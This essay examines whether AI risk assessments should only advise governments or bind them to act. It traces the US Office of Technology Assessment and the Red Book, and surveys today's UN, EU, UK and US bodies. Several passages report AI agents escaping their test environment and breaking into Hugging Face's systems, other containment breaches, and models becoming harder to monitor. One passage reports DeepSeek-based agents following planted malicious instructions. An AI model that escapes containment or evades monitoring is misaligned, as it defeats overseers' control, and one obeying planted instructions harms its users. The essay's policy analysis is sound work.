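# Should AI risk assessments advise policymakers or bind them to act?

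## What does it mean for an assessment to advise or to bind?

An AI risk assessment is an organised judgement of what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Governments began to commission these assessments jointly after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The best known are a series of reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, with guidance from more than 100 experts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews what general-purpose AI can do and what could go wrong, but makes no specific policy recommendations. Nearly all expert bodies in this field can likewise inform a government but cannot make it act.

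The question of whether assessments should bind policymakers predates AI. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, good and bad, meant to inform public decisions. The term became common in the US Congress in the 1960s. Emilio Daddario, who chaired the House subcommittee on science, wrote in 1967 that an assessment should uncover desirable, undesirable and uncertain consequences and set out what each course of action would bring. He called it "an aid to, and not a substitute for, judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* traces that idea into the 1972 act that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which called for Congress to use the office's information as "one factor" in legislation. The people who defined technology assessment therefore made it advisory by definition, but this was a choice, since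 a legislature can give a study of consequences any legal effect it decides on.

### Assessing a risk and managing it

Risk assessment is narrower than technology assessment because it leaves out the benefits. Its usual definition comes from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), commonly known as the Red Book, which answered a question from Congress. By the early 1980s, critics were challenging US regulators' decisions on saccharin, formaldehyde and asbestos, and Congress wanted to know whether separating the scientists from the regulators would help.

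One of its chapters, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, divides the work into four steps. Hazard identification asks whether a substance can cause the harm at all. Dose-response assessment asks how the harm varies with the dose, and exposure assessment asks who meets the substance and how much of it. Risk characterisation combines the answers into an estimate. Risk management is the separate business of choosing what to do, and the committee held that this choice "necessarily requires the use of value judgments" about how much risk is acceptable and what it is reasonable to spend on reducing it. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), its general food law, draws almost the same line. (AI researchers often use "risk management" more loosely, as an umbrella term that includes assessment.)

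Suppose a government panel tests a new AI model and judges that it could give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. This judgment is risk assessment, mostly hazard identification. Deciding whether the company may sell the model is risk management, and the panel could have no special standing to make that decision even if its finding is entirely correct.

The line is less clear than this suggests. The Red Book committee observed that where data run out, assessors have to choose among several scientifically plausible assumptions. Its main example was cancer. The largest animal study on record used 24,000 animals, and its design let researchers measure only the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%. Regulators often cared about risks as low as 1 in 100,000. To estimate those risks, assessors had to extend a curve below the data, and several curves fitted the data about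 equally well but diverged at the low doses regulators cared about. Assessors could rule out some curves on biological grounds, but they could not determine which of the rest was correct.

People who assess whether AI could help someone make weapons have to make a similar inference. Law and caution keep researchers from testing whether a model helps people make a pathogen, so they often test how much it helps with similar but harmless tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Someone then has to judge how far the result applies to making a pathogen.

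The National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) pointed out that legal definitions of acceptable risk also shape what assessors look for. North, who had sat on the Red Book committee, described the distinction between risk assessment and risk management as conceptual in *Relationship of Workshop to NRC's 1983 Red Book Report* (1993). The committee had not asked for a radical reorganisation of agencies, because it thought the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganisation would not fix. It did want agencies to publish their assessments before making decisions, so that outsiders could see where the science stopped.

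### Five degrees of force

An assessment is *advisory* when it creates no legal duty for anyone to answer or act. A *duty to respond* is a legal duty to answer a finding publicly and to give reasons for not following it. A *binding trigger* is a rule, fixed in advance, that requires a named party to act on a specified finding. The *threshold* is the level of measured capability or estimated risk at which the trigger applies. An *override* is a procedure that lets elected politicians stop the required action.

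"Advise" and "bind" describe what an assessment's finding leads to, not how strictly a rule is worded. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) grades provisions by wording and enforceability, from "must" through two kinds of "should" to "may". A "must" rule can still leave an expert finding with no effect if it only requires a company to carry out an assessment and file it.

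| Degree of force | Who carries a duty | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Publication only | Nobody | Everything, including silence |
| Duty to respond | Usually a minister or regulator | The whole decision, provided that reasons accompany a refusal |
| Duty to open a procedure or hold a vote | A regulator or a legislature | The outcome |
| Action by default unless overridden | The company, and the regulator that enforces the default | Whether politicians use the override |
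| Automatic legal consequence | The company or the regulator | Nothing, short of a new law or a successful legal challenge |

Now run the bioweapon finding through the table.

Under publication only, the panel's legal role ends when it posts its report. The company may release the model the next morning. A regulator may investigate and a parliamentary committee may hold a hearing, but neither has to. Action may still follow. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) works this way, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes how closely its reports have tracked the Kyoto protocol and the Paris agreement. But governments negotiated Kyoto's binding emission targets by treaty, and no IPCC finding could have imposed them.

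Under a duty to respond, a named minister must reply to an assessment by a deadline, such as 60 days. The minister could meet this duty by writing, "The panel tested the model without the filters it will ship with, and we are satisfied with the filters." The reply may be wrong, but it is on the record, and critics can check it. The company can sell the model throughout this process.

A duty to open a procedure goes further. The regulator has to start a formal review and reach a decision, or parliament has to vote by a fixed date on whether to restrict the model. Either may decide to do nothing, but neither can put off the decision indefinitely. Much of the duty's effect depends on whether the company must hold the model back in the meantime, because otherwise the decision may come months after the release.

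Under action by default, the finding itself suspends the release, perhaps for 90 days, unless politicians override it. The legislature keeps the last word, but if it is too busy or too divided to act, the release stays suspended, whereas under the weaker arrangements it would have gone ahead. How much power politicians retain depends on the override rule, since a two-thirds vote in both chambers is much harder to get than one minister's signature.

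If the legal consequence is automatic, the release becomes unlawful once the panel makes its finding. The regulator has to enforce the ban, and parliament can lift it only by changing the law. Discretion moves to the people who wrote the threshold and the panel members who decide whether the evidence meets it.

The invented case is close to real ones. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, although its tests had produced no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Anyone who drafts a trigger therefore has to choose whether it applies when tests show that a model could help or when they cannot rule that out. The companies were acting on if-then commitments, which are promises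 to take specified measures if a model shows specified abilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses the term "tripwire capabilities" for abilities that would call for strong and potentially costly measures. If-then commitments are structured like binding triggers, but where they are voluntary, the company sets the threshold, judges whether its own model has crossed it and can rewrite the promise.

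How strictly an assessment binds is also separate from how severe the required response is. Under the World Health Organization's health regulations, a country must notify the organisation of even a single case of smallpox. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the clearest precedent for a trigger that does not require harm to have occurred. The duty is automatic but requires only a notification. A company might prefer that to a default suspension, which is less binding but costs far more. One statute can also contain provisions that bind to different degrees. Under the EU's food law, officials who manage risks have to take scientific opinions into account, may adopt provisional measures when the science is uncertain, and have to inform the public when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a risk. Food businesses face a flat ban on selling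 unsafe food.

An automatic rule does nothing if it has the wrong trigger. Gomez and colleagues found that most incident-reporting triggers in the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, apply only after harm has occurred. A finding that a model *could* help build a weapon would not activate most of them.

### Whether a finding is final, and whether anyone must act on it

People who argue about binding assessments often confuse whether a finding is final with whether it requires action. A finding is final when the experts have finished and will not ordinarily reopen it.

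Under American administrative law, an agency action is "final" if it meets two separate conditions: it completes the agency's decision-making, and it has legal consequences. The term is confusing because "final" suggests only the first condition. The standard case is the Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The Fish and Wildlife Service had issued a biological opinion, an expert judgement on how an irrigation project in the Klamath basin would affect two varieties of endangered fish. The Court held that the opinion met both conditions. It completed the Service's decision-making, and it had legal consequences because it allowed the Bureau of Reclamation to harm the fish only if the Bureau followed the attached conditions. The Court restated the two-part test in 2016.

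How final an assessment is and whether it binds anyone to act are separate matters. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. These summaries are about as final as a scientific text gets, yet nobody has to act on them. Under the smallpox rule, by contrast, the duty to notify arises while doctors may still know very little about the outbreak.

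Whether an assessment is binding is separate from whether it is final. A panel's preliminary bioweapon result could delay a release for 30 days while testing continues, and its final result could oblige no one to act. The distinction matters because someone who thinks the panel may have got the science wrong needs a retest or an appeal, while someone who accepts the science but thinks the panel should not decide about releases needs an override.

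### The dispute

Supporters of binding assessments worry most about delay. AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years, so a government that starts to debate its response only when a finding arrives will often be debating a model that is already out of date. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls for policies that "automatically trigger" when AI reaches set capability milestones, and for mandatory risk assessments with enforceable consequences. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about the speed of AI progress can accept the same rule, because the strict requirements stay dormant if progress is slow. A legislature that sets the rule early also decides before anyone knows whose model will cross the line, whereas a minister who receives a purely advisory finding has to decide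 when the product is finished and its owner is pressing for an answer.

Critics reply that experts have no mandate to make this choice. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained to a House subcommittee that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions that belonged to Congress, and the Red Book's point about value judgements raises the same worry. Pouget and colleagues also want international assessments of AI to be relevant to policy but neutral about it, so that the assessments keep their scientific credibility and stay out of global politics. If a finding can halt a product, everyone with money in the product has a reason to fight over the finding. The methods are also young. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no consensus on what the state of the art in modelling AI risk is.

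Supporters of triggers can at least partly answer the complaint about mandates. If the legislature writes both the threshold and the consequence, elected politicians have already made the value judgement, and the panel only reports whether a model has crossed the threshold. This works to the extent that the threshold is clear, and at present it mostly isn't. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework for regulating AI has specified what "acceptable risk" means in measurable terms. A panel that applied a vague threshold would be deciding, in part, where the threshold lies. But a minister with an advisory report faces the same vagueness, and has to decide where the threshold lies later and under more pressure.

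## What can today's AI risk assessment bodies make anyone do?

The best-known bodies that assess AI risk for governments can force almost no one to act. Most can only publish their findings or pass them on. The exception is the European Union's scientific panel, whose 60 experts can send the European Commission a *qualified alert*, a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the companies that make such models, then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, and it may decide not to.

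| Body | Who created it | What its finding obliges someone to do | Degree of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly, August 2025 | Nothing | Publication only |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Nothing | Publication only |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government, November 2023 | Nothing | Publication only |
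| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US Department of Commerce, June 2025 | Nothing | Publication only |
| EU scientific panel | AI Act of 2024 and a Commission regulation of March 2025 | The AI Office must evaluate an alert and decide whether to act | Duty to open a procedure, but with no duty to explain the outcome |

These grades come from the five bodies' founding texts. None of the bodies reaches the fourth degree, at which a finding stops a release unless politicians intervene.

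### Reports that nobody has to answer

The UN panel has the widest membership and the least power. The UN General Assembly created it through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), under which it produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. The panel may study the questions that governments have to decide but may not tell them what to decide. The IPCC has long described its reports in nearly the same words. The resolution also confines the panel to the non-military domain, so it can examine whether a public chatbot helps an amateur make a pathogen but not how an army uses AI.

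The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They synthesise existing research, and the resolution gives them no right to demand documents from a company or to test its models. The UN has to support them out of existing resources, topped up by voluntary donations. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

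No one has to respond to this panel's findings. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and others. The meeting's co-chairs write a summary. After the second Dialogue, in 2027, the co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings", and the results will feed into a wider review of the UN's digital policy. The panel's co-chairs also hear the General Assembly's views up to twice a year. The resolution "encourages" UN agencies to consider the panel's work when they help countries that lack AI expertise, and this is the firmest request it makes of anyone who might use that work.

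The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States later objected to the panel. An American representative said that the US would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" and complained about how the UN had chosen the panel's members, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The first objection is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which gives the panel no authority over anyone.

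The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It adds that clear evidence may come too late for policymakers to act on. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. If the panel had only its annual reports, it might have to hold a finding made in August for nine months.

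The panel can get around this by issuing thematic briefs, and the first one shows how fast it can work. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, and the panel released its brief about two months later, on 21 September. It released an unedited advance version, timed for the week when world leaders gather in New York.

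The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must be "non-prescriptive", which limits what it may recommend but not how alarming its findings may be. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the panel's brief, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, says that the incident combined three things researchers had warned about for years: the agents had a goal their makers did not intend, they were able to pursue it, and their surroundings let them. He stresses that this happened in a real system, not in a laboratory. The panel concludes that stopping this incident is no assurance that people can reliably keep AI agents under control. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat its uncertainty as reassurance either. It reviews practices from other risky fields, such as incident reporting in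 aviation, and leaves the choice of what to do to governments.

The panel can move this quickly partly because its findings don't need UN approval, whereas the IPCC has to wait for governments to approve its summaries. But this also means that no government has endorsed the brief, so a government that dislikes it can ignore it without contradicting anything it has signed. Two months is fast for an international panel, but a company can release a new model at any point during that time.

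The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, but likewise no treaty or statute gives its conclusions any effect. Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the other writers decide what goes in. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The team also published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, because the field was moving too quickly for a yearly report. Like the UN's thematic briefs, these updates get findings to governments sooner, but they do not change what governments have to do in response.

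### How a qualified alert works

The EU panel is different because it exists to help a regulator enforce a law. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms, and the Commission describes most of them as academics. Bengio is a member, and he also co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Their job, under the AI Act's *Article 68 Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, is to "advise and support the AI Office".

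The alert is the one tool that goes beyond advice. The European Commission's *Article 90*, which is part of the Act, sets out the grounds for an alert. A separate set of rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), sets out most of the procedure.

1. Members of the panel decide to prepare an alert. They can do this at any time and need no request from the AI Office.
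2. They must have reason to suspect one of two things: that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.
3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which is 31 of the 60.
4. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure channel. It has to name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.
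5. The AI Office evaluates the alert and decides, within two weeks, whether to launch any of the measures open to it under the Act. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.
6. If it does launch a measure, it first informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The panel's secretariat then picks three panel members to advise the Commission on the measure.

The panel needs only "reason to suspect", which is much less than proof, so it could send an alert about the bioweapon model even if tests had merely failed to rule the danger out. It also doesn't have to wait until someone has been harmed, as most of the Act's incident-reporting triggers require. The second ground can be even easier to establish. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Act presumes a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than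 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A panel that knows the training figures can compare them with that number.

The vote is harder because the rule counts all members, not just votes cast. An expert who abstains or misses the vote in effect votes against the alert, unless the panel adopts a procedure that treats silence as consent. The regulation also provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so an expert who prepares an alert on their own initiative is apparently not paid for it.

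### Where "shall" gives way to "may"

*Article 90* makes action optional for both the panel and the Commission. The panel "may" provide an alert, and the Commission, once it has one, "may exercise the powers" that the Act gives it. The Act requires only that the panel give reasons for its alert and that the AI Office tell the Board about any measure it takes.

The duty to evaluate an alert and reach a decision comes from the implementing regulation, which uses the word "shall". The Commission wrote that regulation and could amend it with the help of a committee of member-state representatives, without asking the European Parliament to pass a new law. So the strongest obligation any of these bodies can currently create is one the Commission has placed on its own office and could largely remove.

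The AI Office can also postpone the two-week deadline by asking the panel for more information, which it can do at any time before it decides. The two weeks run from the day the alert is complete, and the alert no longer counts as complete until the panel supplies what was requested. This is reasonable if an alert has a gap in its evidence, but it also gives a reluctant office an easy way to delay its decision.

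The regulation does not require the AI Office to tell the panel or the public why it has closed an alert. The procedure therefore does not fit neatly into the five degrees of force. The AI Office has to open a procedure and finish it, which is the third degree, but it does not have the duty to give public reasons that defines the second degree. If the panel sent an alert about the bioweapon model, the AI Office could close the file without recording any reasons for critics to check.

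If the AI Office does decide to act, it can have the Commission demand documents and information from the company, evaluate the model, and request measures to reduce the risk, up to taking the model off the market. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. The company must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack, among other duties. Designation adds no duties for a model that already has this status, as a leading company's newest model usually does.

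The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but only for breaching the Act. Even if an alert is right that a model is dangerous, the Commission must still establish that the company broke a rule before fining it. The Commission decides separately whether to take each step, from the first letter to the fine, and an alert doesn't oblige it to take any of them.

### Asking for information

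The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company. This takes fewer votes, one third of the members (20 of 60). The regulation requires the panel to show that it could not do its task without the information and that it is asking for no more than it needs. The AI Office weighs the request against the company's trade secrets and has two weeks to process it, with the same power to pause the deadline.

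If the AI Office refuses a request for documents, it must tell the panel why. It must also report regularly to the Board on the requests it has received and what it decided. But it does not have to give the panel reasons when it closes an alert, which is a formal warning from a majority of the experts. It is hard to see a principle behind this difference. The drafters may have treated a request as a matter between the panel and the office, and an alert as a tip-off that an enforcer can choose whether to follow up, as the police can with a report from the public.

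Only a rapporteur, the panel member who leads a particular task, may request data, and the Commission appoints rapporteurs in consultation with the panel's chair. Read literally, the rules may leave 20 experts who want data for an alert they started themselves with nobody to request it. If a request does succeed, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task see the documents, and only for a limited time. The other members would then have to vote on an alert without having read the evidence.

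The panel can also hold hearings with outside parties. Three members can ask for one, and a chair who agrees may ask the secretariat to organise it. The secretariat must publish the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions. A hearing may be more useful than an alert for members who want the public to know about a concern.

### Has the panel used its powers?

By early December 2026, no qualified alert had become public. The European Commission's page on the panel lists none, and *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission's account of the 23 November meeting, does not list any either. This is weak evidence that the panel has sent none, because the rule requiring the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations does not mention alerts. The rule also has exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, and members must keep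 what they learn in their work confidential.

The panel has helped with an inquiry that the Commission opened anyway. The panel was about two months old when the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about incidents in which AI developers had lost control of their models. That month the Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, which had disclosed breaches of its own, and the panel contributed questions. The AI Office wanted to know about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

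So far the Commission has not gone beyond asking questions. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urge the EU to go further and be ready to use evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

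The law may not cover this case at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Stanciuc notes that the Act exempts research. But Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. If the exemption applies, a unanimous alert would not help, because the panel can prompt the Commission to use its powers but cannot extend them.

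In October the Commission was already willing to act, so an alert would have added little to what it knew. The panel would need an alert most if a majority of its experts saw a danger that the Commission preferred to leave alone, but the Commission's own office could then close the alert without explanation. The office might hesitate, because ignoring a warning from 31 experts would look very bad if the warning came out after a disaster. But a UN brief also creates that kind of political risk.

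The AI Office may also be short of people. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the office's powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That may be enough to decide within two weeks whether an alert deserves a closer look, but perhaps not enough to evaluate several companies' models at once if several serious alerts arrive together.

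### Testing by agreement

The British and American institutes have something that the UN panel lacks, which is hands-on access to new models. They got it by asking.

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, is part of the government's technology department. The government's founding paper stated that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. Its influence comes from testing. In late 2024, for example, the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release. The companies had agreed to the tests and received the results. A developer that gets a worrying result can fix the problem, add safeguards or release the model anyway, and the founding paper gives the institute no means of stopping the release.

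The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a turn away from regulation. Under its new terms, CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

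CAISI can also test models without the developer's agreement if anyone can download them. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them. Few published findings on AI risk are as specific, but this one did not require anyone to act, and American companies could keep using the model.

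The two institutes can examine an unreleased model closely, but their founding terms give them no power over what happens next. The EU panel can start a legal procedure but has no right of its own to test a model, although the Commission may appoint individual panel members to carry out evaluations on its behalf. The institutes' access is voluntary, so a developer that disliked an institute's results could stop cooperating, whereas one that refuses a formal demand from the Commission for access to its model risks a fine.

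## Why was the US technology assessment office given no power?

The scientists who advised Congress on the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) told it to give the office no power over technology, and Congress went further than they asked. Daddario proposed a technology assessment board in 1967, mainly to start a discussion. His subcommittee then asked the National Academy of Sciences how such a body should work. An academy panel replied in July 1969 and gave its reasons in *Approaches and Recommendations*, a chapter from the National Academies Press.

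### The panel's argument

The panel's starting objection was that existing agencies judged the same technologies they were responsible for. The Federal Aviation Agency was responsible for getting a supersonic airliner developed, so it was poorly placed to fund a study of sonic booms. The panel thought that a duty to protect the public also compromised an agency's judgement. It did not want a new assessor to be responsible for protecting the public from dangerous drugs, as the Food and Drug Administration was, presumably because an agency that is blamed for a bad drug has a reason to overestimate the danger. The panel therefore concluded that the assessor should not promote or regulate technology.

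The panel called this stance neutral. *Neutrality* means taking no side among policy choices. It differs from accuracy, since a neutral body can get its facts wrong, and from independence, since a body that answers to nobody can still campaign for a policy.

Many people at the time supported creating an environmental agency that could forbid any technology it judged too harmful. The panel, however, did not want its assessor to have authority to "clear" new technologies. If other organisations needed its approval, it would no longer be a body with "no ax to grind". The panel also strongly doubted that any agency could hold so much authority without facing political pressure "that it could not resist", and it expected "prompt corruption and ultimate collapse" to follow. This danger is a form of *capture*, in which a public body's judgement bends towards the interests of those it assesses, is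 funded by or answers to. At the very least, the panel thought, people would come to suspect the assessor's judgements as much as any regulator's. The panel named no agency to which this had happened, so this part of its argument was a forecast.

The panel would have opposed giving an agency the power to clear technologies even if the agency could withstand the pressure. Choosing between technologies means choosing between people's interests and values, such as faster flights for some and quieter towns for others. When a government makes and enforces that choice for everyone, the choice is political, and the panel held that it belongs to elected politicians or to regulators with narrowly defined duties. The panel said that letting one authority settle all such conflicts "would be incompatible with representative government". It wanted the assessor to have the power "to study and to recommend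 but not to act".

This is a strong argument against giving one agency a veto over all technology, which is what the panel had in mind. It is weaker against milder arrangements. The point about values barely applies to a duty to respond, and it is much weaker against a binding trigger if the legislature has set the threshold. But the point about pressure still applies to a trigger, because a company could still lose its product over a finding.

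### How could a powerless office matter?

The panel admitted that its position involved "something of a paradox". It wanted the assessor to be neutral but also influential, and it did not want to add one more voice to the many already calling for change.

The panel proposed placing the assessors close to policymakers but giving them no power over policy. One group would work in the White House science office, with the National Science Foundation paying for outside studies, and this operation might eventually have a budget of about $50 million. Another group would serve Congress and could have the power to subpoena information from government agencies. The panel considered an independent board whose members neither the president nor Congress could easily remove, but rejected it because distance from politics would also separate the board from the people who make decisions. Instead, it expected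 openness to keep the assessments neutral, with public hearings when affected groups asked for them and spokesmen for interests too weak or scattered to organise.

The panel also saw risks in being close to Congress. A joint committee of both chambers would attract attention, but its politics might corrupt its work. An office serving the whole of Congress might be "politically colorless to the point of ineffectuality". The panel left the choice to Congress, and warned that institutions serving Congress had often felt obliged to answer any legislator's request and so had lost control of their own priorities.

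The panel also expected a purely advisory assessor to have some influence, because companies would worry about how it might view a new product even if they didn't need its permission to sell it. Most members thought this would change the kind of innovation companies pursued without reducing the amount, though one, Morris Tanenbaum, did not fully agree.

Some critics thought the panel still left too much to experts. *Public Participation and Technology Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service survey of the bill's history, quotes the law professor Harold Green, who argued that assessment was "not an appropriate function for experts" because the public should weigh benefits against risks through its elected representatives. Green wanted an institution that would press the risks of a technology on Congress vigorously, in language ordinary people could follow, so that the risks got as much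 attention as the benefits. The panel had used the point about values to keep experts away from decisions, and Green extended it to running the assessment. His institution's job would have been to argue one side, so it would not have been neutral in the panel's sense.

### "Technology arrestment"

Other opponents did not believe assessment would stay advisory. At hearings in 1970, the economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee that societies were too complex for any committee to work out the effects of a technology, even a past one. He said that if Congress wanted a cleaner environment, it should charge polluters a fee and leave the solution to the market. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited* (Kunkle, 1995) treats this testimony as a sign of a wider suspicion that assessment really meant regulation. Critics began to call it "technology arrestment" and "technology harassment". Much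 of this hostility came from industry, including men at Lockheed and Bell Laboratories.

Daddario told Ruff that regulation was "exactly what we do not intend to do". After that, the bill's supporters talked less about managing technology and more about information. They had a good case that Congress needed better information, because the president had a large scientific staff and Congress had very little. Committees often relied on testimony from scientists whose own programmes needed the money. Charles Mosher, the senior Republican on Daddario's subcommittee, told the House that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

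In this version of the argument, Congress was protecting its own power. The OTA could strengthen Congress against the president by giving it better facts, but would become another rival if it could make decisions. Supporters of the bill therefore had to promise that the OTA would do very little by itself.

They made these promises on the House floor on 8 February 1972. Delbert Latta, a conservative Republican from Ohio, objected that the committee's report described the OTA's board as a "policymaking body". John Davis, who had taken over the subcommittee from Daddario, conceded at once that the phrase was "an unhappy choice of words" and said the office would have no policymaking powers with respect to Congress. Mosher called it "solely" a servant of Congress. Marvin Esch, a Republican supporter, said its functions were informational, "not functions of control, or even recommendation".

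The academy's panel had wanted its assessor to be able to recommend policies but not impose them. Esch's last phrase ruled out recommendations too. The House science committee had already dropped the power to recommend in September 1970, according to *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, a guide for members of Congress by Hahn and Chalk (1972). The committee may have been trying to protect the bill from being attacked as regulation. But a recommendation obliges nobody to act, so dropping that power did little to protect representative government, though it spared members of Congress the embarrassment of having their own office tell them publicly what to do.

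### The Brooks amendment

The promises did not satisfy Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat. The committee's bill gave the OTA an eleven-member board made up of four members of Congress, four members of the public appointed by the president, the OTA's director, and the heads of two agencies that worked for Congress. Brooks counted both agency heads as the president's people. He concluded that they and the four public members would pick the director, leaving Congress outvoted seven to four. He told the House that a president with that majority would not need much skill to run the office.

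The count was questionable, since the two agencies existed to serve Congress, but members cared about Brooks's argument. His amendment replaced the board with ten members of Congress, took away the director's right to start studies, and left the office itself with no power to issue subpoenas. The House adopted the amendment by 29 votes to 19, with most members absent or not voting, and then passed the bill by 256 to 118. Democrats favoured the bill by 180 to 39, while Republicans split 76 to 79. Kunkle concludes from the debate that the bill would have failed if its supporters had not presented the office as helping Congress against the president.

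Brooks wanted the majority party to have more seats on the board, but Mosher and Davis wanted the parties to have equal numbers, and the Senate sided with them. The Senate also restored some of the director's power to start work, although Brooks had testified that Congress could not let "any staff member" do so independently. Most of the Senate's version became law when President Nixon signed the *Technology Assessment Act of 1972* on 13 October.

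| | House committee's bill | After the Brooks amendment | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Four members of Congress, four members of the public, two agency heads and the director | Ten members of Congress, with more from the majority party | Six senators and six representatives, split equally by party, and the director without a vote |
| Who could start a study | Committee chairs, the board or the director | Committee chairs or the board | Committee chairs, the board, or the director in consultation with the board |
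| Who could issue subpoenas | The office | The board | The board, by majority vote |
| Role for the public | Four seats on the board | None | Ten of the twelve seats on an advisory council |

### The office's working rules

Under the Act, the board set the OTA's policies and appointed the director to a six-year term, but could remove the director sooner. The academy's panel had suggested that only a vote of both chambers should be able to remove the director of such an office. The board's chairmanship alternated between the Senate and the House with each new Congress. A committee chair could request a study on their own initiative, or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members, but individual members of Congress could not. Mosher explained that the studies would be too large for individual requests and would deal with major decisions before a committee.

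The office could not run laboratories or test facilities, but it could hire outside contractors. Its one firm right was to information from executive agencies, which were legally required to supply whatever it requested. Nobody was required to do anything with the results of its studies.

The OTA did not even have to publish its reports. The House passed a bill under which they "shall" be freely available to the public, apart from the usual exceptions for secrets. The Senate changed this so that the reports had to go to the committee that asked for them or to other appropriate committees, and "may" go to the public. This put the OTA slightly below "publication only" on the scale of five degrees of force.

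The Act required the office to identify alternative ways of reaching a goal and to compare their effects. It did not forbid recommendations. One clause bars the board from reporting a recommendation unless a majority of its members agree, which implies that it could make one. The board was split evenly between the parties, so if all twelve members voted, a recommendation would have needed at least one vote from each party. But the OTA worked as Esch had promised, setting out options without saying which to choose. The Congressional Research Service quotes Peter Blair, who wrote a history of the OTA, as saying that its assessments were designed this way.

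### How early warning faded

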